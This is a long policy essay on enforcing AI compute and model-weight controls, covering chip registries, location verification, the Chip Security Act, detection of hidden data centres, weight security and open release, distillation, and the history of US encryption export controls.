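Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to high-bandwidth memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. If these companies and their governments cooperate, officials can count chips before they are sold, which is much simpler than looking for them among thousands of buyers.

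Koopmanschap and Barten think this is enough to keep new chips inside the system today. In the worst case, governments could stop production at the few factories that matter. A secret replacement would be infeasible for now, because factories for frontier chips are too large and complex. But their analysis covers only technical feasibility. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would all have to agree to stop production, which would be enormously expensive for them.

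Losing even a small share of chips can matter. Suppose factories make five million AI chips a year and 1% disappear on the way to monitored sites. That is 50,000 chips, enough for five clusters of 10,000 or 500 clusters of 100. This loss might be tolerable if breaking the rule took a cluster of 10,000 chips, but it would be a serious failure if 100 were enough.

### Registries

A chip registry lists chips by serial number, with the owner and location of each. Ideally, the manufacturer makes the first entry and every later owner has to report a sale or move. Seven of the eight proposals include a registry of chip locations, but the United States doesn't have one. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export.

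A registry mostly helps by exposing contradictions. If a company can't show all the chips it has imported, as happened with Megaspeed, it has to explain where the rest are. With a registry, officials could notice missing chips without waiting for the manufacturer to investigate, and could see which buyer last reported having them.

Officials still have to compare the list with real chips, but they can check a random sample. Suppose a site has registered 10,000 chips and 500 are missing. If inspectors ask to see 60 chosen at random, the chance that at least one is missing is about 95% (1 − 0.95^60). If only 100 are missing, inspectors need to ask for about 300 for the same chance of catching a missing one. This works only if the inspectors choose the serial numbers themselves and each chip proves its identity electronically, since a printed label is weak evidence.

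### Cloud providers' records

A chip's location doesn't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a processor in Singapore, which might be running ordinary cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. A location check would give the same result in both cases.

Cloud companies can use their records to tell these cases apart, because they know who pays, how many chips each customer rents and for how long. Regulators could require them to verify customers' identities, as banks do, and to report unusually large rentals. A customer renting 10,000 H100s for 29 days, enough for about 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation, would use about seven million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, the bill would be about $14 million. Few customers spend that much in a month, so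 a reporting rule at this level would cover few of them. A rule set at 10^23 FLOP, where the bill would be about $140,000, would cover many ordinary businesses and research groups.

A provider only sees what customers rent from it, so somebody has to combine records from different providers. The records also show the amount of computing more clearly than its purpose. A large rental could be for training a model or running a popular one, and a regulator would usually have to ask the customer which it was.

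The United States has begun to regulate this market with a new Commerce Department rule that restricts China's remote access to advanced computing (Kurland 2026, *New Export Controls on Remote Access*). The new rules cover Malaysia and Singapore, and Nvidia plans to apply them worldwide (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Such rules are easiest to enforce against providers that buy chips openly and want to buy more. A company that owns its chips and doesn't rent them out has no customer records to inspect.

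### Checking where a chip is

A study by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared ways of checking chip locations. Feldgoise explained the results to Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. The team wanted a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and judged that only physical inspections and signal-timing checks currently meet all four criteria.

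| Method | How it works | Meets all four criteria? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Officials or auditors visit the site | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends chips to an inspector | No |
| Video inspection | The owner shows the chips on camera | No |
| Inventory management tools | Software keeps track of the chips an owner has | No |
| Geolocation | A chip's location is estimated from signal timing, satellite signals or its network connections | Signal timing only |

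All the methods that failed fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability.

In a signal-timing check, a trusted server sends a message to a chip and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond the reply takes. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in five milliseconds, the chip must be within 500 kilometres, so it can't be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres away.

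A slow reply proves much less, because cables rarely run in a straight line and network equipment adds delays, so a chip in the right place can look farther away than it is. The method therefore works best with trusted servers near the data centres it checks. The reply must also come from the right chip, so the chip signs it with its own secret key, a process called attestation.

CSET estimates that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually good enough for export controls, which mainly depend on which country a chip is in, but not for a rule that every chip must stay in a monitored building, because the check can't reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart. A state that wanted to halt large training runs would still need inspectors to confirm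 that the chips were in the right building and see what they were doing.

### Comparing the cost of inspections and timing checks

CSET's researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating for each what physical inspections and timing checks would cost and how many diverted chips each method would find. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks. That is a strong result, although the two methods may have tied in some scenarios, and any simulation depends on what its designers assume about smugglers. Feldgoise also said that timing checks have serious limitations, and that inspections are useful for following up on what the checks find.

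Inspections seem to do worse because they are expensive and BIS has few officials to carry them out. A new enforcement position would cost about $484,000 a year, and each overseas official handles about 65 end-use checks a year, so a visit costs roughly $7,400. If American exporters had sold chips to 500 foreign data centres, visiting each one every three months would take 2,000 visits a year, which would require about 31 officials and $15 million. BIS has 25 officials overseas for all controlled goods.

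The $15 million is a small part of the $179 million increase the administration requested for BIS enforcement, so the gap between visits is a bigger problem than the money. In three months, 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could complete three training runs of 10^25 FLOP each. A timing check can run every day, and once the servers and software are in place, each additional check costs almost nothing.

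Frequent checks also add staff costs, because someone has to investigate the failures. Suppose a million chips report daily and one in a thousand misses a check for a harmless reason, such as maintenance or a network fault. An agency that already has more leads than it can handle would get 1,000 false alarms a day. Officials would have to ignore isolated failures and look for patterns, such as hundreds of chips from one buyer that stop reporting in the same week.

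Feldgoise expects location checks to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but says nobody can know how much smuggling the extra expense would deter. BIS could also track selected shipments without checking every chip. In August 2025, Reuters reported that American authorities had hidden trackers in some shipments of Dell and Super Micro servers (Crouse 2025, *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips*). Such trackers can help build a criminal case, but only against someone the authorities already have reason to watch.

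### Controls built into chips

An on-chip control is a function in the hardware, or in the software built into it, that reports or limits what the chip does. Attestation is one of the mildest controls. Four of the eight proposals include mechanisms that would let a chip help verify what it is computing, and four include a way to disable chips. Some would limit how fast chips can exchange data, which would make it harder to combine them for a large training run. Three include offline licensing, in which a chip needs a new authorisation from time to time to keep working.

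Licensing has a large advantage over tracking. Officials can learn from a location check that a chip has gone missing, but they may never find it or may have no power to seize it. A chip that needs a new licence every few months would become useless to a smuggler even if nobody found it. This would help most in countries where American officials can't investigate.

A licensing system would also give the licence issuer a great deal of power. A foreign hospital or bank would have to trust that the issuer would never withhold a licence in a political dispute, and that a mistake or cyberattack would not stop thousands of machines at once. A failed location check causes an investigation rather than an outage. For most commercial customers, regulators would therefore find attestation much easier to defend than a shut-off.

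New controls also do little about old chips. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia says the attestation its tracking software uses works only on its two latest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, which excludes the H100. If the world's computing capacity doubled every year and every new chip had controls, the chips that exist now would supply only an eighth of the total after three years. But they would all still work, and an evader needs enough chips for one training run, however small a share of the world's supply that is.

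### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would have required advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, to have security mechanisms before export. Exporters would also have had to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main terms. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a security mechanism for every covered chip that is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably, "to the maximum extent practicable", whether the chip has been illegally diverted. It can be software, hardware or a physical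 measure, and the department decides which kinds are acceptable.

Periodic on-site audits would count as a mechanism under the Act, so it would not necessarily require location checks in every chip. Rehman objects that "periodic" doesn't mean random or unannounced, and an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them. The objection is sound, but the Commerce Department could fix this by requiring short-notice visits in its regulations. CSET's researchers recommend that BIS initially accept any method that meets their four criteria, which for now would mean timing checks and physical inspections.

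Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* sets out a range of checks that could be in place in about a year, so the deadline is realistic if officials start early. But if Congress passed the Act this month, the requirement might not begin until December 2027. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, a capability that requires 10,000 chips today could by then require about 3,300.

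In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add the Act and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill. Chow (2026) reports China's objections in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. One of the other measures, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The other, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment. All three were still only candidates for inclusion in November, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026).

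On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the sponsors needed to attach the measures to the defence bill. Congress has passed such a bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act now has a good chance of becoming law. As of 4 December, however, leaders had not released the final text, which may differ from the House version.

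### Security, feasibility and cost

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) that the Act would create new points where hackers could try to get into a system. It also complains that putting the Act into the defence bill has inhibited debate. Some critics compare the proposal to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the government to read messages.

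The Center for AI Safety, which supports the Act, replies that a location check gives nobody a way to decrypt a customer's data. It adds that companies would hold the location data themselves and notify the authorities only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This answers the fear of surveillance well, but it is less convincing on hacking, because any software that reports from inside a data centre can have flaws, whoever receives the reports. The risk is smaller if the software can only sign a reply than if it can also change settings or stop the chip.

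Foreign buyers may distrust the checks. Beijing summoned Nvidia's representatives in July 2025 over location tracking and other alleged security risks in the H20 chip, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). Chinese buyers are not supposed to get the most advanced chips, so their distrust is less of a problem for the Act than distrust among customers in Europe, the Gulf or Southeast Asia. If those customers began to prefer chips without tracking, the checks would cover less of the world's supply.

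It has become harder to argue that chip tracking is infeasible. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who supports the Act, says that Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that it could do what the Act requires. His account, reported in Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), rests on conversations, not on anything in writing. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), had already concluded that software-only timing checks seemed feasible and relatively cheap, and suggested combining them with a central registry.

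On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and already covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about half a percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI has counted worldwide. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or what will happen to a company that refuses. Three days after the announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered senators' questions about smuggling at a hearing (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

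The software shows that a large company can collect location reports from cooperative customers, but not how reliable those reports would be against a determined smuggler. Voltgrid News notes that a well-resourced opponent may be able to falsify a location. A check can still be useful if it only catches less capable smugglers and makes the others spend more, but officials should not treat a good report as proof of a chip's location.

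The cost to chip owners looks modest because Nvidia provides Fleet Intelligence free. Their main costs are staff time and any business they lose from clients who dislike tracking. The cost to the government could be larger. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* attributes much of BIS's difficulty in stopping smugglers to its very limited resources. If Congress requires location checks without funding staff to investigate the alerts, BIS will mostly learn about more diversions that it can't pursue.

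### How many chips have no known owner

Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the other 4.5 million into 1.12 million attributed to China and 3.36 million held by a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. They expect further research to trace many of these, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

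A million chips would be enough for 100 clusters of 10,000. Most of the chips are probably in ordinary use by companies that don't publish what they own. But the figure is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, and it is far more than a developer would need to break any of the proposed rules.

Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. The facilities Epoch AI has identified hold only about 15% of the chips, or roughly three million. Epoch was looking for large sites it could confirm from public sources, so a government with access to tax, planning and electricity records should be able to find many more. A government could also order large companies to declare their sites, and the companies would have little reason to lie about most of them. The main difficulty would be locating chips held by the remaining owners.

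### What satellites and electricity records can find

Satellite images can reveal large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and must remove that much heat. The chips can fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and very few commercial buildings that size have such large cooling plants. The cooling equipment at a site a tenth as large looks like that of a hospital or supermarket.

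Joshua Clymer tested this in 2025 with software that classifies satellite images. It found every data centre in his sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. The largest of those four used 3.2 megawatts, so the test provides little evidence about sites between 3 and 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents depends on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

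The figure matters because a site of that size, at 40% utilisation, can reach 10^25 FLOP in about a month and 10^26 in about ten. The same calculation for other sizes shows which thresholds satellites could help to enforce:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Visible if nobody hides it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | Mostly |
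| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | Mostly |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | Rarely |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years | Hardly ever |

Satellites are quite useful for enforcing a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, because a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents would need eight years to reach it, and the model would be long out of date by then. The same site would reach a threshold of 10^24 FLOP in only a month. Better training methods have a similar effect to lowering the threshold. If the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls threefold a year, then in about two years a 1-megawatt site will be able to produce in one month a capability that takes a 10-megawatt site one month today.

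These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, but say that no one can rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000. Research from May 2026 found that training spread over many small sites could escape rules that apply to each site separately, but that the cost of doing this rises steeply with the compute threshold.

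Electricity companies can help narrow the search. Data centres use a lot of power at a nearly constant rate, while most commercial buildings use less at night. But smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also run day and night. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, some using as much as 500 megawatts. Steady use of 10 megawatts therefore justifies an inquiry, but is not enough to suspect a customer of hiding a data centre. Electricity records are less useful for finding a 0.1-megawatt site, because millions of customers use that much power.

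The cost of a search depends on how many sites officials would have to visit. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, which was probably an undercount, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. If one official can make 65 visits a year, 21 officials could visit all 1,325 of the larger sites in a year, while visiting 30,000 sites would take about 460 officials. These visits could still miss a hidden data centre, because it might not be on any list.

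Some detection methods also require permission. Satellites can photograph any country, but aircraft, which give a closer view, need access to its airspace, and investigators can't examine electricity records unless the utility or its government hands them over. The methods that might find smaller sites therefore work best in the countries that already cooperate most.

### Whistleblowers and financial records

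Builders, electricians, technicians and former employees may know that a building contains more computing equipment than its owner admits, and they can report it however small the site is. Five of the eight proposals include protection for whistleblowers.

Tips are useful even if most are wrong. Suppose 10 of 20,000 small data centres are breaking the rule. A random visit has a one in 2,000 chance of finding a violation. If one tip in ten is correct, a visit prompted by a tip is 200 times as likely to find one. At 65 visits a year, random visits would find one violation about every 31 years on average, while visits prompted by tips would find six or seven a year, as long as new tips kept coming in. Rewards and a safe way to report would probably raise the detection rate at small sites more than better satellites would.

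Whistleblowing is less likely to expose smaller sites because they need fewer staff. Staff may also not know that the work is illegal, since a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like any other. Reporting channels should therefore accept tips about undeclared equipment even if the informer doesn't know what it is used for.

A developer that keeps its site small to avoid satellites also has to hide it for longer, because training takes longer, and this gives the authorities more time to find it. Suppose tips and other leads give them a 5% chance of finding a hidden site in any month. Their chance of catching a run would then rise from 5% if it lasts one month to about 39% if it lasts nine and a half.

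Chip purchases also leave a financial trail. At the average price in the Super Micro case, 10,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $177 million, not including the building or electricity. A buyer spending that much usually needs a bank, an insurer and a freight company, and each keeps records. Investigators can look for companies that have bought millions of dollars of servers but have no obvious customers, or for imports that don't match the data centres a buyer claims to own.

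Investigators can trace chips from outside the country concerned. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), published by the research organisation C4ADS, used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate records to trace three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users. It also mapped the ownership of a company that had imported $4.6 billion of chips. BIS and federal prosecutors are now looking more closely at the companies around a sale, including freight forwarders, banks and data centre operators, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. Those companies have more reason to ask questions if they could be punished for ignoring an obvious diversion.

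Only two of the eight proposals include financial intelligence, which seems an oversight for rules aimed at large clusters. It would help less with small clusters, because a hundred H100-equivalents would cost about $1.8 million, an ordinary purchase for a medium-sized business. Banks that reported every payment of that size would overwhelm investigators with harmless transactions.

Different methods can make up for one another's gaps if they fail for different reasons. Suppose satellites have a 60% chance of finding a large site within a year, and tips and financial records each have a 30% chance. If these chances are independent, the authorities have an 80% chance of finding the site by at least one method (1 − 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.7). For a small site, where the chances might be 2%, 10% and 5%, the combined chance is only 16%.

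## Controlling model weights, and the record of encryption controls

A group that gets hold of a finished model doesn't need a hidden data centre to train one. The weights of DeepSeek-V3 take up about 671 gigabytes, at one byte for each of its 671 billion parameters. They fit on a portable drive, and a one-gigabit-per-second office connection can send them abroad in about an hour and a half without going through customs.

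If smugglers take 1,000 chips from a declared site, an inspector can find 1,000 empty slots, but a thief who copies weights leaves the original in place. Each smuggled chip adds only its own capacity, whereas stolen weights can be copied any number of times. If a developer stops 95% of serious attempts at theft, there is still a 64% chance that at least one of twenty independent attempts succeeds (1 − 0.95^20).

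Nobody can recall weights once they are public. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers. Within about a week someone had posted the weights on a public forum, and Meta's takedown requests could not remove the copies people had already made. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that people who download a model can also remove its safeguards.

### The Diffusion Rule's licence for weights

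The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 is the only American attempt to license the export of model weights themselves. It added entry 4E091 to the export control list, covering the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could send such weights to most places without a licence, but not to countries under an arms embargo, according to the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

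AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) also applied American law to weights that a foreign developer had trained abroad in a data centre equipped with controlled chips. Since Nvidia designs most of those chips, BIS was claiming authority over nearly every frontier developer.

Approved data-centre operators would have had to keep the weights on dedicated devices and limit how fast data could leave through each interface. If an interface was fast enough to let the weights out within six months, the operator would have had to restrict it to a few well-defined functions. For a 671-gigabyte model, that threshold is only about 43 kilobytes a second. Limiting outgoing data is a sensible way to protect such a large file, because answers to users are tiny by comparison.

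BIS exempted open-weight models, since American export rules don't cover published software. It also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced open one, so the threshold would rise as developers published larger models. According to National Law Review, a model built on an open one stayed exempt unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the total for the most advanced open model, whichever was higher. For example, if the most advanced open model had taken 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would have needed no licence, and a developer could have added up to 7.5 × 10^25 operations to an open one.

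This made some sense, because guarding a closed model achieves little if anyone can download a better one. But a developer could escape the licence requirement by publishing the weights, which would also make them available to the governments that BIS wanted to keep them from. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that the exemption would push countries with restricted chip access towards open models, with China as the main supplier.

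The licence requirement was never tested. When BIS issued the rule, no model was publicly known to have passed 10^26 operations. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule. A year later the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, Congress's audit office. The department had said it would formally repeal the rule but had not taken the necessary steps.

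### How much there is to protect

Weight controls can only protect the lead that closed models have over open ones. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel put the performance gap at about 15% in early 2026 and expected it to keep closing. *Beyond the Binary* describes open models catching up within a few months. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models lagged by about three months on average, and the best ones, now mostly Chinese, are still only some months behind.

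If open models lag closed ones by six months, even perfect security for a newly released closed model would keep its abilities from everyone else for only about that long. Security is worth more before release. If a developer keeps a model private for four months, a thief who steals it on the first day of that period has it ten months before an open equivalent appears.

These averages may hide larger gaps in the abilities that matter most, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. The gap would also widen if the Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights, so the value of guarding American ones depends partly on decisions in Beijing.

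### Stopping theft

The usual standard for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published by RAND, a research organisation. It defines five security levels by the attackers each should withstand. It also identifies 38 distinct ways to attack, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

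| Security level | Attacker it should withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Skilled individuals and small groups looking for an easy target |
| 3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

Companies don't publish their level. *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, puts most frontier laboratories between levels 2 and 3, and says a few of the most advanced may be starting on parts of level 4. This is one specialist's estimate, but it fits what Anthropic said in May 2025 when it tightened security for Claude Opus 4. The company required two people to approve access to the weights and limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them, but said these protections did not cover the most sophisticated state attackers.

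Level 5 is still at the design stage. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first version of a standard for it, came out in May 2026. Laboratories therefore probably can't yet comply with any rule that depends on keeping weights from a determined major power.

Security up to about level 3 is one of the easier duties to enforce. A regulator can hire professional attackers to test the companies, and it won't meet much resistance because developers don't want to lose an asset as expensive as their weights. But a company will spend only enough to protect itself. If a theft would cost the developer $1 billion and the public another $10 billion, a $200 million measure that makes theft five percentage points less likely would save the company only $50 million on average. The company would therefore lose money on the measure, even though it would save the company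 and the public together $550 million.

Companies now mostly decide for themselves how well to protect their model weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies, most of which promise stronger protection once a model shows certain dangerous capabilities. California requires large developers to describe their security but sets no minimum level. Adding a minimum would be a modest change to the law, and a regulator could check compliance at perhaps a dozen firms.

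Even excellent security for model weights does not protect the methods used to produce them. RAND noted in July 2026 that a company can keep its weights on a few secured servers, but that ideas about training exist in code, documents and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems to benefit firms in China. He had uploaded files to a personal account over about a year.

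### Stopping open release

A company can hardly publish a frontier model in secret, since it publishes the model for other people to use. The detection rate is therefore close to 100%, far above any estimate for chip smuggling. If an illegal release would bring the developer $200 million in extra business, a penalty slightly above $200 million is enough to deter it. At the 25% detection rate that Epoch AI assumed for smuggling, the penalty would have to exceed $800 million.

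A government could enforce a ban on open release against a company in its jurisdiction, but the ban would have to apply before publication, because a fine can't retrieve the weights afterwards. A fine would also do little to deter an employee who leaked the weights out of conviction, so controlling them is partly a matter of preventing theft.

Washington has shown little interest in such a ban. In 2024 the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, advised the government to monitor open models and act only if the evidence of risk passed certain thresholds. In August 2026 the White House finished a voluntary framework for reviewing AI models, but it is keeping the text private. According to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*, the framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, although those are the only ones a developer can't withdraw after a mistake.

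Companies have also lobbied hard for open models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations warned against broad restrictions, according to Lawfare. Their letter, published by Microsoft (2026), calls open weights part of the foundation of American leadership in AI. Brookings (2026) argues that domestic rules penalising open models would let other countries take the lead in developing them. An article in Just Security adds that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build a frontier model, and will build on Chinese ones if American developers stop publishing theirs.

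This is a good argument against a purely American ban while Chinese models are nearly as capable, but a much weaker one against requiring tests before release. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026. Only one met all four of the evaluation standards they propose, and most met none. Requiring tests would be as easy to enforce as a ban, because the regulator would only have to ask for the results when a model appeared. Developers could also still publish most models.

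China is now closer than the United States to controlling open release. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not accessing them over the internet. Days later, an account linked to state television said DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

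Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, reports that the account also said AI companies could carry on with their commercial work "as usual". The government therefore doesn't seem about to stop publication, although officials can refuse a release once companies have to register each one. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that Beijing wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them.

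### Stopping imitation through a model's outputs

A competitor can learn from a closed model without having its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a model many questions and trains another model on the answers. Developers routinely and legitimately do this with their own models, but doing it with someone else's is disputed.

In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, and it repeated the accusation to a congressional committee in February 2026. The same month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly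 half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

These allegations come from a competitor and don't establish how much of the Chinese models' ability came from the copied answers, but they do show the scale of the enforcement problem. The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy ordinary customer could easily reach, so Anthropic had to find the pattern across accounts.

Compute thresholds wouldn't catch this either. If each of the 16 million exchanges gave 2,000 tokens of useful text, the total would be 32 billion tokens. Training a model with 37 billion active parameters once on all of that text would take about 7 × 10^21 FLOP (6 × 37 billion × 32 billion). That is less than a tenth of the tightest limit on further training in the treaty drafts, and less than a thousandth of the European threshold.

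A company can close suspicious accounts, check identities and limit how much of its model's reasoning it reveals. These measures make imitating the model harder, but an imitator can still open new accounts or buy access through a reseller. Breaking a company's terms of service is also a weak basis for punishing a foreign firm. In the summer of 2026, some American officials suggested retaliating with export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, according to Tech Policy Press, and the Treasury secretary said that sanctions were "on the table". These penalties would come after a company had trained on the model's answers.

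The government has tried once to control access itself. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the company could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. According to an article in Lawfare, this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

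The order followed a warning that a researcher at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the demonstration had turned up only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. The department later eased the restrictions, as Tech Policy Press reported.

Its legal authority was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that export rules cover the release of technology, and that a user who sends a prompt sees neither the weights nor the code. The government could argue that distillation makes access equivalent to release. But people can also reconstruct source code, with effort, from a compiled program, and giving a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as an export under the rules.

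The episode shows how completely a government can control a model that exists only on its developer's servers. One letter to the developer cut off a product with hundreds of millions of users within hours. But this control is crude. To stop imitation while keeping the service open, someone has to distinguish customers who are learning from the answers from those who are only using them, and of the three tasks, enforcers are least able to do this one.

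### How the United States tried to control encryption

Governments have tried before to stop the spread of something people can copy for free. One example is encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until late 1996, American export law treated strong encryption as a munition, under the same rules as missiles, because intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign communications.

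In June 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that gave ordinary users strong encryption for email. Copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years for exporting a munition without a licence, then closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had printed the program's source code as a book, because the export rules did not cover books. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and turned it back into a working program.

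The Clinton administration tried a compromise in April 1993. Its Clipper chip would encrypt telephone calls strongly, but two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key and could combine the halves with legal authorisation. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could defeat the feature meant to guarantee the government's access. Few people outside government bought the devices, foreign customers had no reason to want a phone that the US government could listen to, and the project had ended by 1996.

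Limits on key length had more effect on the encryption people used. Each additional bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try, so a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as much work to break as a 40-bit one.

| Key length | Possible keys | US export rules | Fastest early public break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | Easy to export from 1992 | 3.5 hours on about 250 workstations, January 1997 |
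| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | From 1997, if the company promised to build in a way to recover keys | 56 hours on a machine costing less than $250,000, July 1998 |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | Widely exportable from January 2000 | None |

Technical progress made these numerical limits obsolete, as it does compute thresholds, though in the opposite direction. Faster computers made the permitted products too weak to protect anybody.

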